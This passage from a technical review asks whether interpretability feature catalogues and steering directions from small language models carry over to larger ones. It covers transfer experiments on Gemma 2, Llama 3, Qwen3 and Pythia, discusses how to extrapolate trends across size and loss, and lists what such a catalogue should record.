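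Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. But structural features are also active more often, and the fitting method favours common directions, so frequency may explain part of the difference.

The feature that changed its role normally makes attention heads in GPT-2 Small attend to the start of the text, which effectively switches them off. In GPT-2 Medium, it did this to one head but made another more active. This is only one feature, and because the map is inexact, the transferred direction may have included part of another feature. Still, a catalogue that describes only when a feature is active would not reveal such a change.

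### A failed transfer does not mean a missing feature

Chen and colleagues also transferred directions that make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. The table shows how often the response was in the intended language for five of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B model, own direction | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
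| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

Both models have a direction that reliably produces Greek, but the map between the models did not match one to the other. The failed transfer therefore does not mean that a feature is missing. The researchers fitted the map to web text, and directions for languages more common in that text generally transferred better, so the text may have contained too little Greek.

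The transferred direction worked more than half the time in six of the 20 languages and at most 4% of the time in twelve, so an average would be misleading. The larger model's own direction is not always a good baseline. In French, the transferred direction did far better, probably because the method failed to find a good French direction in the larger model.

### Steering much larger models

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved steering directions between the same two Gemma models. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, the transferred directions changed the larger model's preferences much as its own directions did. They leave open whether directions from a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

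Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map between models to the vectors that models use to score tokens, rather than to activations. In most cases, steering directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models had much the same effect on the 8-billion-parameter model as its own directions. Token vectors were arranged similarly across sizes in most of the models they compared, but not in Gemma 2, so comparing token vectors alone would have been a poor guide to whether steering directions can transfer between Gemma 2 models.

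In these comparisons, the larger model is at most about eight times as big as the smaller one. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers a much wider range, mapping a direction from Qwen3-1.7B into larger models, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters, with 22 billion active for each token. The direction encourages a model to continue a solution instead of stopping to check it. On 400 mathematics problems, it shortened output by 30% in the small model and by 32%, 30% and 35% in the models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Random directions sent through the same maps made output 3.5 to 7.2% longer.

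The savings are similar partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each larger model and, among the settings that met an accuracy rule, chose the one whose saving was closest to the small model's. The experiment is good evidence that this direction works at all four sizes, but the steering strength was not predicted from the small model. The experiment also tested only one direction, so it doesn't show how much of a whole catalogue would transfer.

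A second test comes closer to using a catalogue. Vitenko trained a pair of models to describe Qwen3-1.7B's activations in words and rebuild them from the descriptions. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variance in the small model, but only 33% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 39% in the 30-billion-parameter model.

He then looked at about 960 points in each comparison where the small and large models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start checking their work. The descriptions were mostly about the text and reflected this difference only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. A small model's catalogue could fail in the same way, by describing a large model's activations sensibly but leaving out what is particular to that model.

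### Similarity between feature spaces

Lan and colleagues asked whether features relate to one another in similar ways in different models, even if their individual directions differ. After pairing features, they removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and similar tokens, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They then measured how closely the main directions of the two sets of features could align, and whether features far apart in one model were also far apart in the other.

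The alignment score between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The score for distances was lower, at 0.195, but random pairs scored almost zero. Some groups of related concepts also aligned well. The alignment score for 24 emotion features in the two smallest Pythia models was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

These scores cover only the features that remained after filtering, typically about 20% of the pairs. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens. A concept that occurs once per 100,000 tokens would have about an 80% chance of not appearing in that sample, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare features.

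Bello and colleagues compared dictionaries for the same two models without pairing the entries first. A linear map rebuilt the 2B dictionary from the 9B one with a total error of about 114, which was much lower than the error for random matrices. But if all 16,384 dictionary vectors have length 1, as is common, an unrelated dictionary of the same width would leave an error of about

$$\sqrt{16{,}384}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}}\approx113.$$

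The random matrices may have done worse only because their values were larger, so the comparison is weak evidence that the two dictionaries are related.

### Conflicting advice from the three views

Suppose a large model's catalogue has an entry for Havering and a small model's does not. On the capacity view, this is expected because models learn rarely used skills last. Researchers should then search the large model for other rare concepts and for features that build on many others. On the gradual view, the small model probably has a weak version of the entry, so researchers should first do a better search of the small model. On the training view, researchers can't safely draw either conclusion until they have compared models with similar training text and loss.

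Comparing a small model with an early checkpoint of a large one that has the same loss can help explain why their feature catalogues differ. It may not help someone who wants to use the small model's catalogue to describe the finished large model, which is the one people use, because matching the loss removes part of the difference they need to predict.

The views also differ on whether a small model's descriptions still apply to features that both models seem to share. If large models mostly separate the same features more cleanly, the descriptions should still apply, perhaps with less unrelated activity. If size or training reorganises features, each description needs checking again. The transfer experiments give a reason to check, since even a feature that transfers successfully can affect a different part of the computation. A small model's catalogue is therefore best treated as a list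 of hypotheses, with more confidence in common structural features than in rare or specific ones.

### When a trend supports extrapolation

A single small model can show that a feature is possible at that size, but it gives no trend to extend. Models of several sizes trained the same way can show whether a feature becomes stronger, splits or gains influence as models grow. Researchers can then set aside the largest model and predict its results from the others. If the prediction error is no larger than the variation between training seeds, they can reasonably extend the trend to a somewhat larger model.

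A clear trend across small models may not continue in larger ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared five Pythia models and found that the number of steerable concepts rose with size overall but levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A prediction based only on the models up to 2.8 billion would probably have been too high for the largest. A flat trend can be just as misleading. Among the Gemma-3 models, only the largest relied on the line break for its rhymes.

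The choice of horizontal axis matters too. Suppose a feature's strength depends only on loss, and researchers measure it in three models trained on the same text:

| Parameters | Loss | Strength of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 billion | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 billion | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The feature's strength rises by 0.1 with each doubling of size, so a plot against parameters predicts 0.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model. If that model has trained on much more text and reached a loss of 2.1, the correct figure is 0.7. Researchers can't detect this error from the three original models, because size and loss change together across them. Adding a small model trained for longer would separate the effect of size from the effect of loss.

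Loss is not always the right axis for prediction either. Outlier dimensions increase more smoothly with falling perplexity than with model size, but changes to the training recipe can greatly alter massive activations while barely changing perplexity. Researchers should therefore try several axes and prefer the one that best predicts the features of models left out of the fit.

### What a catalogue should record

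A catalogue that others can use for such predictions should include:

- **Model size.** This means width, depth and the layers searched as well as total parameters. The best match for layer 20 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B was layer 33 of 42 in the 9B model.
- **Loss.** Researchers should measure it on public text, with separate figures for different languages and subjects, and correct for differences in vocabulary.
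- **Training data.** The record should cover the amount and mixture of text, any later training for chat, and the text used to fit maps between models. Chen and colleagues had less success transferring directions for following instructions, and suspect that this was because their map had not been fitted to the special markers in chat prompts.
- **Dictionary size.** This means the number of entries in use, along with the training method and the usual number of active entries.
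- **Frequency floor.** This is the rarest frequency at which the search still finds, say, half of the concepts known to be in the model. Below it, a missing entry says very little.
- **Seeds.** Each entry should have a record of how often it reappears in dictionaries trained with other seeds, and in separately trained copies of the model where these exist.
- **Causal tests.** These should give the effect of amplifying and removing the feature, the strength used, and the effect of random directions. After a transfer, they should also include the larger model's own direction.

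*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* offers a possible format for the causal tests. It uses stitching to move a feature into another model, then has a language model rate how similar the steering effects are, from 1 for shared to 5 for exclusive. The Greek direction in Gemma 2 could look exclusive on such a test even though both models can be steered to produce Greek. A catalogue should therefore also report how often the same stitching map succeeds with features that both models are known to have.
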